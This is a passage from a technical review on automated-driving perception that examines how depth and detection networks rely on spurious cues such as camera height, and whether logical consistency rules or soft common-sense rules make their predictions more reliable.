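The networks were trained on KITTI and tested on nuScenes, which was recorded in different cities with different cameras. The table gives the average error in the estimated distance to cars.

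| Detector | KITTI | nuScenes | nuScenes, beyond 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUP Net | 0.89 m | 1.45 m | 6.20 m |
| DEVIANT | 0.87 m | 1.26 m | 4.50 m |

The new filters reduced the error by 2 percent on familiar data and by 13 percent on nuScenes. We would expect this pattern if the filters made the network rely less on peculiarities of KITTI. But the two datasets differ in too many ways to tell which false rule, if any, the network relies on less.

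The same paper lists Ground-Aware, a detector that uses ground-plane information. On KITTI's own test set, it scored 21.7 for easy cars and 13.3 for moderately difficult ones, compared with 20.1 and 14.2 for GUP Net. The ground may help more with easy cars because they are mostly close, and the ground formula is most precise at short range. This comparison involves no change of camera, so it is evidence only about accuracy.

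### Moving the camera up or down

In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed only the height of the camera. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, to train detectors on images taken from the height of a car and test them on images taken from 0.70 m lower, as on a small delivery robot, or 0.76 m higher, as on a truck. They scored the detectors by average precision for 3D boxes, in percent, counting a box as correct only if its 3D IoU with the true box was at least 70 percent.

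| Detector | 0.70 m lower | Training height | 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUP Net | 9.5 | 53.8 | 7.2 |
| DEVIANT | 8.6 | 50.2 | 6.3 |
| GUP Net with ground formula only | 1.0 | 26.6 | 5.4 |
| GUP Net with learned average | 8.3 | 56.5 | 9.5 |
| GUP Net with simple average (CHARM3R) | 19.5 | 55.7 | 27.3 |
| GUP Net trained at the test height | 71.0 | 53.8 | 62.3 |

DEVIANT does no better than GUP Net here, because its filters encode how the image changes when the camera moves forward, which doesn't help when the camera moves up.

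CHARM3R computes two distances for each object and averages them. One is the network's usual estimate, and the other is calculated with the ground formula from the true camera height and the contact point the network predicts. At truck height, the usual estimate was too short by 0.63 m on average and the ground estimate too long by 0.55 m. Averaging the two within the network brought the mean error to −0.02 m.

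The usual estimate errs in the expected direction. Raising the camera moves an object down in the image, and a network that associates "lower" with "closer" will underestimate its distance. The error of the ground estimate is harder to explain. Kumar and colleagues offer a proof, but it includes the change in camera height without the movement of the contact point. With both included, the formula gives exactly the right answer. In the earlier example, raising the camera by 0.76 m moves the contact point from 72 to 105 pixels, and 720 × 2.41 / 105 is still 16.5 m. A more likely cause is that the network misplaces the contact point in images from an unfamiliar height. If so, the two errors cancel by accident, and they might cancel less with another detector.

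With the learned average, the network learned how much weight to give the ground formula. This version had the best score in the table at the training height, but scored hardly better than plain GUP Net at other heights. Training did not push the network to rely on the formula, because its usual estimate was already good at the training height. The simple average worked better at other heights because the network could not reduce the formula's weight.

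Even so, CHARM3R recovered less than half of the score that training at the test camera's height would give. It did even worse on real images. The researchers trained detectors on nuScenes, with a camera at 1.51 m, and tested them on CODa, a dataset from a campus robot with a camera at 0.75 m. Under a looser criterion of 50 percent overlap, the score for cars rose from 0.02 to 0.30, while a detector trained on CODa reached 28.56. On nuScenes, the added geometry lowered the score from 18.42 to 14.80. The two datasets also differ in traffic and surroundings, which correcting for height does not address.

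### When the geometry is wrong

The flat-ground rule is also a cue that can fail. If the road rises half a metre over the 30 m between the car and an object, an average slope of only 1 degree, the object appears 28 pixels below the example camera's horizon and the ground formula gives a distance of 43 m. If the road falls by half a metre instead, the formula gives 23 m.

Kumar and colleagues describe a way to handle uneven roads, where the network predicts a slope for each pixel and the formula takes it into account. They did not test it because they consider flat ground a reasonable assumption for most driving within some distance. They also note that slopes in almost all real datasets stay below 10 degrees, but as the example shows, much gentler slopes can matter at 30 m.

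Objects that do not touch the ground cause a more dangerous error. If a load sticks out of the back of a lorry, 1 m above the road and 10 m ahead, its lower edge appears 47 pixels below the horizon, and the formula gives a distance of 25 m. MonoDepth would probably make a similar mistake, since it placed the pasted triangles according to their lowest point.

Calibration errors carry over into the distance estimates. If the value used for camera height or focal length is 10 percent too large, every distance from the ground formula is 10 percent too long. An error in tilt affects distant objects more, as the braking example showed. The estimates are therefore only as accurate as the latest calibration, and a heavy load in the boot can later change both height and tilt.

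### Which cues current models use

Depth models have improved greatly since MonoDepth. According to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), the latest ones learn from tens of millions of images. Because those images are so varied, a model can no longer rely on a single camera height. Many current models also estimate the focal length or take it as input.

Recent depth models still mainly get the scale wrong. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recent models on 4,406 everyday images. They counted an image as a failure if the predicted distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for fewer than half of its pixels. The best model failed on 7.7 percent of images. In 78.8 percent of failures across the models, the shape of the scene was right and only the overall scale was wrong. Giving the models the true focal length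 and other camera data mainly affected the scale, but many failures remained.

One of the datasets contains the same camera movements over a table with and without objects on it. Adding the objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 models. So current models may well use the familiar sizes of objects, which the networks of 2019 did not use. But the objects also added texture and shape, which could also have reduced the error.

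Digital zoom tests whether a model accounts for focal length. Cropping the centre of a photograph and enlarging it twofold doubles f, h and y, so both formulas give the same distance as before. *Zoom In, Scale Out* (2026) reports that current models mistake such a zoom for moving closer. The paper links this error to reliance on apparent size, but a model that relied on vertical position and missed the change in focal length would make the same error.

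An assumption about camera height also seems to persist. *Every Camera Grows Up* (2026), which studies models that generate video, avoids measuring camera height with single-image depth models because they bias estimates for extreme viewpoints towards the height of a person. *Zero-Shot Monocular Depth Estimation for Visual Perception in Lower-Limb Prostheses* (2026) found that four large depth models gave broadly correct scenes from a camera at knee height. However, that test rescaled the predictions to match the true depths before scoring them, so it could not detect errors in scale.

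The old reliance on vertical position is clearest in models that combine images with language. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) sorted questions about which of two objects is farther away by whether the farther object was higher or lower in the image. In one benchmark, it was higher in 80.9 percent of questions and lower in only 10.7 percent. Qwen3-VL, a model with 235 billion parameters, answered 73.3 percent of questions correctly when the farther object was higher and 41.7 percent when it was lower. On an easier benchmark, the two scores were much closer, at 98.1 and 90.8 percent.

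More training on spatial questions had mixed effects. With two million examples, the gap shrank from 34 to 3 percentage points for one small model on the easier benchmark, but grew from 22 to 37 points for another on the harder one. To rule out other differences between the photographs, Min and colleagues also rendered a tunnel with objects on its floor, walls and ceiling, where height in the image has no link with distance. The models still did better when the farther object was higher in the image.

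Vertical position is a fairly good cue to distance in ordinary photographs. Zou and Marttinen (2026) found in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* that the lower of two objects was closer in 76.3 percent of pairs with a clear difference in vertical position. The larger object was closer in only 58.1 percent of pairs with a clear difference in size. In rendered scenes where vertical position pointed to the wrong object, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL chose the closer one 42.8 percent of the time. Yet a simple classifier could recover the correct depth order from the model's internal representation of the two objects in 99.0 percent of these scenes.

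The model therefore already had the geometric information but relied on it too little, much like the bird classifiers that Kirichenko and colleagues repaired by retraining the last layer. Zou and Marttinen strengthened the internal depth signal without changing the model's weights or giving it the answer, which raised accuracy on those scenes to 71.4 percent. On real photographs with misleading positions, accuracy rose less, from 75.0 to 80.6 percent, and the accuracy of the largest Gemma model they tested fell from 52.8 to 47.2 percent.

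## Do consistency rules between labels make networks more reliable?

Consistency rules make a network's labels agree with each other and often raise accuracy a little, especially when annotated data are scarce. But they offer little protection against spurious correlations, because they compare labels only with other labels. A network that recognises a red light by the cars queuing in front of it breaks a consistency rule only if it also labels the light green.

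### Turning a rule into a penalty

A network that describes road scenes usually gives each label its own value between 0 and 1, so it can give the same traffic light 0.8 for red and 0.7 for green. With a threshold of 0.5, it reports both. To discourage this during training, developers need a measure of how badly the values break the rule "not both red and green". This measure has to change gradually with the values so that gradient descent can lower it.

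Fuzzy logic provides such numbers by treating the network's outputs as truth values between 0 and 1. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, and a function called a t-norm replaces "and". A t-norm gives the ordinary answer when both values are 0 or 1, and a value from 0 to 1 otherwise. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2023) compares the three most common t-norms. Here, r is the red value and g is the green value. The penalty is 1 minus the truth value of the rule, and its slopes show how strongly training pushes r and g down.

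| T-norm | Truth of "not both" | At r = 0.8, g = 0.7 | Slope for red | Slope for green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 − rg | 0.44 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Gödel | max(1 − r, 1 − g) | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(2 − r − g, 1) | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The Gödel version pushes only on the lower of the two values, while the Łukasiewicz version pushes equally on both until they add up to 1 or less.

The semantic loss starts from probabilities instead. As Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, define it, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's labels obey all the rules K:

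−ln Σ_{y obeys K} Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x)

The sum runs over every permitted combination of labels y, and the product treats the labels as independent. In the example, the permitted combinations are neither colour (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), red only (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24) and green only (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). Their probabilities add up to 0.44, so the loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82.

For this single rule, the sum equals the product version's truth value. The two approaches differ when there are several rules. A fuzzy loss adds up one penalty per rule, so listing the same rule twice doubles its penalty. The semantic loss depends only on which combinations are permitted, not on how developers write the rules.

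### Which label the penalty lowers

The product penalty is rg, where r and g are the values for red and green, so its slope with respect to each value is the other value. It therefore pushes green down harder than red, because green has the lower value, even if green is the correct label.

The imbalance is larger in the raw scores, which the network computes for each label before a sigmoid function maps them to the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid has slope r(1 − r), which is small when r is near 0 or 1. The push on the raw score is therefore 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.112 for red and 0.8 × 0.21 = 0.168 for green, or 1.5 times as much. In general, the ratio is (1 − g)/(1 − r). If the red value were 0.99, the penalty would push 30 times harder on green. The semantic loss divides both pushes by 0.44, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

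Suppose the light is green. On an annotated image, cross-entropy pushes the red score down by 0.8 and the green score up by 0.3. If the product penalty is added with a weight of 1, green still rises, by 0.3 − 0.168 = 0.132. With a weight of 2, the penalty outweighs the annotation and green falls. On an unannotated image, only the penalty applies, so training lowers the score for green, the correct label, more than the score for red.

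The rule also allows a light with no colour, so a network can satisfy it by lowering both values. A second rule requiring every traffic light to show some colour would prevent this.

### The rules of ROAD-R

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) tested such rules in *ROAD-R*, adding 243 of them to an existing set of 22 videos of driving on real streets, each about eight minutes long. The annotations mark every road user and traffic light with a box and give it labels from a set of 41, of which 10 describe the kind of agent, 19 describe actions (including the colours of traffic lights) and 12 describe locations.

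Of the 243 rules, 214 forbid two labels from appearing together, such as red and green or car and pedestrian. Two require every box to have an agent and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. The others link one label to several, for example "if an agent is crossing it is either a pedestrian or a cyclist". Together, the rules permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels. No rule requires a traffic light to have a colour.

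The researchers kept a rule only if every annotation in the dataset satisfied it. This excluded the true rule that an agent cannot move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some incorrect annotations violated it. They also left out rules like "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because people do not always obey them. A network trained on that rule might have learned to miss people who cross elsewhere.

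Rules that are not true in general can pass the same test. One of the 243 is "A cyclist cannot brake", which probably holds in the annotations because the label "brake" is defined partly by lit brake lights. Another forbids a light from being red and amber at once, although British and German signals show both together just before green. Such rules do no harm while the labels keep the same meaning. However, checking a rule against a dataset shows only that it holds in that dataset, and a spurious correlation can pass the same check.

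### Violations and accuracy

Giunchiglia and colleagues first trained six video networks without the rules. They turned the networks' output values into labels using thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. At every threshold, more than 90 percent of the predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9 the figure reached 99 percent.

The rule violations are probably less serious than they sound, because missing labels may well account for many of them. If no label passes the threshold, the prediction breaks exactly two rules, the ones that require an agent and a location, and the networks broke about two rules per prediction. But all six networks also produced real contradictions by labelling some lights both red and green. More accurate networks were not necessarily more consistent. RCGRU was more accurate than C2D but broke the rules more often.

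The study measures accuracy with frame mean average precision (f-mAP). For each label, it ranks the predicted boxes by the network's confidence in that label and calculates average precision from the ranking. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box with that label by an IoU of at least 0.5. The f-mAP is the mean of these average precisions over all labels, given here in percent, and does not take broken rules into account.

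The researchers then added the fuzzy penalties to the training loss. The Łukasiewicz version did best on average at this overlap. It raised four networks' scores by 0.9 to 1.4 points, left one unchanged and lowered another by 0.3. The Gödel version lowered RCGRU's score from 30.78 to 29.57. None of the penalties significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule.

One reason may be that a fuzzy rule can be fully satisfied while the strict rule is broken. If the only agent values are 0.4 for car, 0.3 for van and 0.3 for bus, they add up to 1, so the Łukasiewicz penalty for "there must be at least one agent" is zero, although no agent passes a threshold of 0.5.

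### Correcting labels with a solver

To guarantee that the predictions followed the rules, the researchers corrected the network's finished output with a MaxSAT solver. Such a solver must satisfy all hard conditions, here the 243 rules, but may violate soft ones, here the network's 41 predicted labels, for a penalty. It finds the permitted combination with the lowest total penalty. This problem is intractable in the worst case, but with these rules the solver took only about a millisecond.

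The first policy weighted every change equally, so the solver changed as few labels as possible. For a light labelled both red and green, removing either colour takes one change, so the policy does not favour the correct one. This policy lowered the accuracy of all six networks by 0.16 to 0.40 points.

Another policy based the penalty for changing a label on the label's reliability, multiplying its average precision by the network's confidence in its current prediction. Suppose the average precision in the example is 0.5 for red and 0.6 for green. With confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for removing red and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for removing green. The solver therefore removes red, even though the network was more confident of it. This policy never lowered accuracy, but barely raised it.

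The table gives f-mAP for each network. "Rule loss" is the Łukasiewicz penalty, and "weighted correction" is the policy based on reliability.

| Network | No rules | Rule loss | Fewest changes | Weighted correction | Rule loss and weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 27.86 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 31.03 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 31.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
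| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 31.63 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 31.02 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.47 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.56 |

The best result, 31.81, is 1.03 points above the same network without rules. The loss contributed 1.00 points of this gain in accuracy, although it hardly reduced violations. The correction removed every violation but added only 0.03 points. The researchers reported the best of three weights for the loss and nine thresholds for the correction, so the gains are probably slightly too high.

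The guarantee can fail if someone later lowers the threshold. When the solver removes a label, the program sets its value to 0.001 below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the corrected light has 0.499 for red and 0.7 for green, so lowering the threshold to 0.4 brings both colours back.

### Fewer annotations, larger gains

A fuzzy loss can need a lot of memory, because the standard implementation compares every rule with every label for every candidate box. Stoian and colleagues estimate that 200 rules, 50 labels and ten frames with 55,000 candidate boxes each would require about 100 gibibytes. Most rules mention only two or three labels, so they rewrote the calculation to skip the labels each rule doesn't mention. They could then train with all 243 rules on a graphics card with 24 gibibytes of memory, where the standard version could handle at most 40 rules.

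They used this to vary the share of the ROAD-R annotations available for training:

| Annotations used | No rules | Best rule loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 (Gödel) | 1.85 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 (Gödel) | 3.95 |
| 50% | 31.56 | 34.07 (Łukasiewicz) | 2.51 |
| 75% | 33.57 | 34.39 (Gödel) | 0.82 |
| 100% | 33.39 | 34.42 (Łukasiewicz) | 1.03 |

Trained with the rules on 20 percent of the annotations, the network scored nearly as well as it did without rules on 50 percent. When it was trained on all the annotations, only the Łukasiewicz loss helped, and the Gödel loss lowered the score by 1.23 points. The network without rules did slightly worse with all the annotations than with three quarters of them, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

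The rules also helped when training included frames without annotations. The researchers trained on 10 percent annotated and 10 percent unannotated data, and switched the rules on after an initial phase of ordinary training. The product version then reached 27.24, which is 2.75 points more than ordinary training on the annotated part alone. Without the initial phase, it reached 25.79, and the Łukasiewicz version did worse than it had without the extra frames. This fits the arithmetic above. On an unannotated image, the penalty favors the more confident label, so the network's confidence has to be somewhat reliable before the rules are switched on.

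### Layers that cannot break a rule

Some researchers build the rules into the network's last layer, so that the network cannot output a forbidden combination of labels. The semantic probabilistic layer, which Bortolotti and colleagues use, multiplies the network's probability for each combination by 1 if the rules permit it and by 0 if they don't, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

For the light in the example, the most probable combination was "both", at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The layer sets this to zero and divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.44. The probability of red alone rises from 0.24 to 0.55, green alone from 0.14 to 0.32, and neither from 0.06 to 0.14. The output is now a red light, which is consistent but wrong if the light was green.

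*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) provides constraint layers as a software package. Developers write the rules in a text file, one per line, and attach the layer either during training or only when the network makes predictions. The package's example file for traffic lights requires every light to have a colour, a rule that ROAD-R lacks. On ROAD-R, training with the layer raised f-mAP from 28.8 to 30.3 percent. This gain is slightly larger than the best one from the rule losses with all annotations, and the layer also guarantees that predictions follow the rules.

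Such gains may not hold on other tasks. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, generated artificial tasks in which every correct answer obeys a known set of rules. They compared a plain network with three alternatives. The first, CCN+, is a constraint layer that earlier researchers used on ROAD-R. The second repairs the plain network's outputs with a solver that changes as few labels as possible. The third predicts the labels one after another, taking the earlier ones into account, but is not given the rules. The table shows how each alternative changes accuracy, the share of examples for which every label is right, in percentage points relative to the plain network.

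| Training examples | Constraint layer | Solver repair | Labels in sequence, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +0.8 | +5.3 | +8.4 |
| 400 | 0.0 | +6.1 | +9.4 |
| 4,000 | −0.6 | +2.9 | +6.1 |
| 16,000 | −1.3 | +1.7 | +3.9 |

The rules again helped less as the data grew, at least beyond the first few hundred examples. Buleshnyi and colleagues suspect that the constraint layer did worse than the solver because it corrects labels with a heuristic, while the solver finds the nearest permitted answer exactly.

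Using a solver to repair predictions with as few changes as possible helped here but lowered accuracy on ROAD-R. The different ways of measuring accuracy can explain this. When a prediction counts as correct only if every label is right, one that breaks a valid rule is already wrong, so repairing it cannot lower the score. ROAD-R scores each label separately, so a repair that removes a correct "green" and keeps an incorrect "red" lowers the score.

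The network that predicted labels in sequence did best without any rules. In a related comparison on tasks of the same difficulty, it broke the rules in 1.1 percent of its predictions, compared with 10.5 percent for the plain network. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from predicting each label separately. Developers can reduce it by changing the architecture, but guaranteeing consistency still requires explicit rules.

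### Consistent answers from the wrong cue

None of these experiments tests whether the rules made a network rely less on spurious cues. The ROAD-R studies trained and tested networks on videos from one dataset, the artificial tasks drew their training and test data from the same generator, and none of the experiments changed a cue while leaving the object as it was.

Suppose a traffic light has just turned green, but cars are still queued at it. If a network that relies partly on the queue outputs only red, the answer is wrong but breaks no consistency rule, so a rule loss, solver or constraint layer does not correct it.

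If the network also responds to the lamp itself, the two labels conflict and the rule applies, but the result depends on which label has the higher value. Suppose the queue gives red 0.95 and the lamp gives green 0.6. The product penalty then pushes eight times harder on green than on red, and a semantic probabilistic layer outputs "red only" with a probability of 0.88. With the two values swapped, it would output "green only" with the same probability. The rule can therefore correct a false cue only if the network is already more confident in the reliable one. Networks often learn shortcuts first and rely on them most, so the false label may often have the higher value. Training adds to the problem because the queue and the lamp usually agree in the training images, and the rule does not teach the network to favor the lamp.

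A conflict between labels is still a useful warning because it shows that at least one label is wrong, though not which one. A car could slow down or take a second measurement instead of letting a solver choose. A rule that uses new evidence from the scene could also help settle the conflict.

Because rule losses need no annotations, developers could also apply them to recordings from a new town, where a false rule might start to produce contradictions. In the experiments of Stoian and colleagues, the unannotated frames came from ROAD-R itself, so they contained no new correlations. A direct test would be to erase the queue from images of traffic lights, as Shetty and colleagues did with cars beside pavements, and compare how much the red value changes in networks trained with and without the rules. This would still test only the final labels, and a network can give correct outputs that obey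 every rule while its intermediate concepts mean the wrong things.

### Writing the rules automatically

Writing rules by hand takes time and some training in logic. Giunchiglia and colleagues considered writing 243 rules a negligible effort compared with annotating 22 videos. Formalising traffic law is a larger task. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) is about translating legal text into temporal logic, which can express the order of events. Of the 207 sections of Virginia's driving code, 114 apply to automated driving, and earlier researchers had formalised only 6 of them by hand, which leaves few reference formulas for checking an automatic translation.

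In October 2026, Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether language models can take over this work. They gave 11 open-weight models a description and a list of labels for each of 18 tasks, including ROAD-R. The models had to write the rules as logical formulas and could correct their syntax errors. The researchers then compared the label combinations each formula permits with those the reference rules permit. Precision is the share of the formula's combinations that the reference rules also permit, and recall is the share of the reference combinations that the formula permits. F1 combines the two.

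The best model, gpt-oss-120b, had an average F1 of 0.79, with a precision of 0.80 and recall of 0.84, and 7.8 percent of its formulas had syntax errors. The worst model had an F1 of 0.04. Detailed descriptions that spelled out each rule raised the average F1 across all models from 0.33 to 0.46, so someone still has to know the rules and state them clearly.

Low recall is the more serious error if the formula goes into a constraint layer. The layer gives every excluded combination a probability of zero, so the network can never predict it. In one puzzle task, a small model's formula permitted only 2 percent of the valid combinations, and the predictor's F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.70. If a formula permits too much, the network can still learn from the data to avoid the invalid combinations.

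The researchers trained predictors with formulas from three models, using each model's best format. The formulas from gpt-oss-120b worked in all 18 tasks and matched the reference rules exactly in 16. The other two models produced no usable formula in 6 and 7 tasks, respectively. Where a formula was usable, the predictors did almost as well on average as with the reference rules, with F1 differing by less than 0.03.

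ROAD-R was one of the hardest cases, and the two smaller models failed on it. The formula from gpt-oss-120b permitted 3 percent more combinations than the hand-written rules, and the predictor's F1 score fell from 0.31 to 0.22. The formula may not be the cause, because the score also fell by 0.09 in another task where the formula was exactly right. The training itself may vary that much. Both ROAD-R predictors obeyed the hand-written rules in every test prediction despite these low F1 scores.

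The benchmark also treats the reference rules as correct. Its ROAD-R rules come unchanged from the dataset, so a model that reproduces "A cyclist cannot brake" gets credit for it. Automatic translation can save the work of writing formulas, but someone still has to check whether the rules are true where the car will drive.

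## Can soft common-sense rules correct predictions at inference?

Soft common-sense rules can correct some wrong predictions, mainly when bad weather or overexposure degrades the image but not the evidence the rules use. Experiments have not shown that these rules correct the predictions of a network that relies on a spurious cue, and many of the rules are themselves contextual cues.

ROAD-R's solver forces a network's labels to be consistent with each other. Soft rules can also use other facts about the scene, such as an object's colour or the surface beneath it, and weigh them against the network's score.

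### Probabilistic Soft Logic

*Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Bach, Broecheler and colleagues, 2015) describes a programming language for weighted rules of this kind. Probabilistic Soft Logic (PSL) gives every statement about a scene, such as "object 1 is a pedestrian", a soft truth value between 0 and 1. A rule has a body (the "if" part), a head (the "then" part) and usually a weight. If the body joins two statements with "and", PSL combines their truth values a and b using the Łukasiewicz formula max(a + b − 1, 0). For example, if an object stands on a pavement with truth 0.9 and near a traffic light with truth 0.8, the joint statement has truth 0.7.

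A rule holds fully if its head is at least as true as its body. Otherwise, its distance to satisfaction is the shortfall:

d = max(body − head, 0)

Some truth values come from observation, such as the colour of an object. PSL chooses the unknown ones, such as its class, to minimise the weighted sum

Σⱼ wⱼ dⱼᵖ

where wⱼ is the weight of rule j and p is 1 or 2. Rules without a weight are hard constraints. The result is the most probable assignment if probability falls exponentially as this sum grows.

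The sum is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. If every value must be strictly true or false, finding the best assignment is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

### One rule against one network score

Suppose a network gives an object a pedestrian score of 0.2, and a pavement lies under the object with truth 0.9. The rule "on pavement implies pedestrian" has a weight of 0.957, which is its actual weight in the 2021 experiment by Adilova and colleagues. Let the network's score count as a preference with an assumed weight of 0.5. With squared distances, the combined score y minimises

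0.957 × (0.9 − y)² + 0.5 × (y − 0.2)²

The minimum is the weighted average of 0.9 and 0.2:

y = (0.957 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.957 + 0.5) = 0.66

The rule has changed the prediction from probably not a pedestrian to probably a pedestrian. With p = 1, the preference with the larger weight would determine the score alone, and the score would be 0.9 regardless of the network's output. Adilova and colleagues used p = 2, which produces a compromise between the two preferences.

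This is a simplification. The real program applies all its rules to all objects in the image at once, and requires each object's class values to add up to 1.

### The experiment on corrupted images

Adilova and colleagues used A2D2, a public driving dataset from Audi. They trained ERFNet, a small segmentation network, because its limited accuracy would make any benefit from the rules easy to see. It reached an mIoU of 0.59, with an IoU of only 0.26 for pedestrians. The single class for traffic signs and signals had an IoU of 0.63.

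The researchers used the rules to classify objects as pedestrians, traffic signs or traffic signals. They took the objects' outlines from the annotated masks, their colours from the image, and the distances between them from a depth network. They wrote 20 rules and used PSL to learn the weights from annotated training images. In the test, they took the surfaces under and behind each object from ERFNet's predictions.

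| Rule | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| On pavement → pedestrian | 0.957 |
| On the road and near a traffic signal → pedestrian | 0.899 |
| On the road → pedestrian | 0.768 |
| No white, blue, yellow or red → not a traffic sign | 0.709 |
| Yellow → traffic sign | 0.561 |
| Near a pedestrian → pedestrian | 0.372 |
| Near a traffic sign → pedestrian | 0.00014 |

The researchers then corrupted the test images with artificial brightness, fog, frost or snow, each at five levels of severity. They scored the network on each object by the share of the object's pixels it labelled correctly, and scored the rules by the soft truth value they gave to the correct class. As the corruption grew more severe, the network's scores fell sharply, while the rules' scores fell only slightly. Feeding the network's scores into the rules gave steadier and better results than using the network alone.

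### Why the rules' scores stayed steady

The steadiness came partly from the set-up, because the corruptions did not alter the object outlines or the depth information, and so the rules always had each object's exact location. A real system would first have to detect the pedestrian in the fog. Adilova and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their work as an initial study in a simplified setting.

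The test set contained only about 20 pedestrians, compared with 2,000 traffic signs. Each pedestrian therefore accounted for about 5 percent of the class average, and the network failed on most of them even before any corruption. The sign sample is much larger, but its results have another problem. Brightness and snow add white to an image, and several sign rules test for white. Suppose a sign is red with truth 0.9 and white with truth 0.5, so that "red and white" has truth 0.4. If snow raises the value for white to 0.8, the joint value rises to 0.7, and the rule supports "traffic sign" more strongly because of the snow. In the experiment, the sign rules' confidence scores did rise under these two corruptions, which looks like robustness in a graph of average scores.

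The experiment also provides little evidence about spurious cues. Fog changes how pedestrians look but not where they stand, so the link between pedestrians and pavements was the same in training and in the test. The choice of objects made that link look even more reliable, because the rules were applied only to pedestrians, signs and signals, while real pavements also have bins, bollards and parked bicycles. A more direct test would place pedestrians in unusual spots and other objects on pavements, and compare the errors with and without the rules.

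### Rules that are contextual cues

"On pavement implies pedestrian" is a correlation between an object and its context. A signpost also stands on a pavement, so if the network gives it a pedestrian score of 0.2, the calculation above raises that score to 0.66 as well. When describing their method, Adilova and colleagues name a pavement or street under an object as evidence for a traffic sign too, but their final rules use it only for pedestrians.

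The rule can still separate the classes if annotators outline only a sign's plate and not its post, since the area just below the plate is then often a wall or a hedge. But it then depends on how they drew the outlines, and it could fail with a detector that includes the post.

Other rules among the 20 might correct the error. Fourteen concern pedestrians, and all of these refer to what is under, behind or near the object; none mentions a body, clothing or movement. Five of the six sign rules use the object's own colour, but a person can wear the same colours. For a yellow object on a pavement, with both facts true to degree 0.9, the best compromise between the pavement rule and the yellow-sign rule alone is 0.60 for pedestrian and 0.40 for sign. The result is the same for a yellow sign and a person in a yellow coat, so only the network's score or further rules could tell them apart. No rule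 has "traffic signal" as its conclusion, so the program can reach that answer only by elimination or from the network's score.

Learning the rule weights from data does not solve this. Training almost eliminated the rule "near a traffic sign implies pedestrian", which evidently did not help on the training images. But a rule that holds in the training towns and fails elsewhere still gets a high weight, just as a network would still adopt it, because nothing in the annotations shows that it will fail.

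The rules can also inherit a spurious correlation from the network, because they rely on its predictions of surfaces. Suppose the network recognises pavements by parked cars, and on a street without them gives the pavement a truth value of only 0.2. A pedestrian score of 0.2 then already satisfies the pavement rule, so the rule no longer raises it. The error about the pavement therefore leaves the person standing there with a low score.

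### Reading and reweighting the rules

Adilova and colleagues have a good reply to part of this objection. People can read the rules, check them for consistency and change each weight individually, without retraining the network. A developer who notices that signposts trigger the pavement rule could lower its weight from 0.957 to 0.1, and the score in the example would drop from 0.66 to 0.32. Removing the same correlation from a network is much harder, as the work on locating shortcuts in layers suggests. Developers could also give high weights to rules that protect pedestrians, though this would cause more false alarms.

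However, auditors can only find errors they recognise, and "on pavement implies pedestrian" sounds sensible. Even simple mistakes can go unnoticed. The published list contains the rule for white and blue signs twice, with weights of 0.542 and 0.841, and the two copies act like one rule with a weight of 1.383, the highest of any rule. The network's score also enters the calculation as a single number, so an auditor can't tell from the rules which cues produced it.

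The researchers add in their plain-language article that more specific rules and rules for a particular aspect of recognition need several rounds of revision. Including streets from new places in those rounds could reveal which contextual rules fail there.

### Smoothing labels between pixels

A more widely used form of knowledge at inference is that neighbouring pixels of similar colour usually belong to the same object. A conditional random field (CRF) applies this to a finished segmentation. In the fully connected version, which *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques Applied to Semantic Segmentation* (2017) explains, every pixel is linked to every other pixel. The CRF looks for the labels yᵢ that minimise

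Σᵢ −ln P(yᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ k(i, j) [yᵢ ≠ yⱼ]

The first sum favours the network's predictions. The second adds a penalty k(i, j) for each pair of pixels with different labels. This penalty is largest for pixels that are close together and similar in colour.

*Semantic Image Segmentation with Deep Convolutional Nets and Fully Connected CRFs* (2014) reports clear improvements around object boundaries. Its successor, *DeepLab* (2016), reached an mIoU of 79.7 percent on PASCAL VOC 2012, the best result at the time. Its CRF also removed some false detections. But a stronger network without a CRF was almost as accurate along boundaries as a weaker network with one. The stronger network had apparently learned much of what the CRF added, although a CRF still improved its results.

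Smoothing works best on scattered errors. If a network labels a whole cow as a horse because the cow stands on a road, all the cow's pixels have the same wrong label, so smoothing gives the CRF no basis for changing them.

### Knowledge graphs

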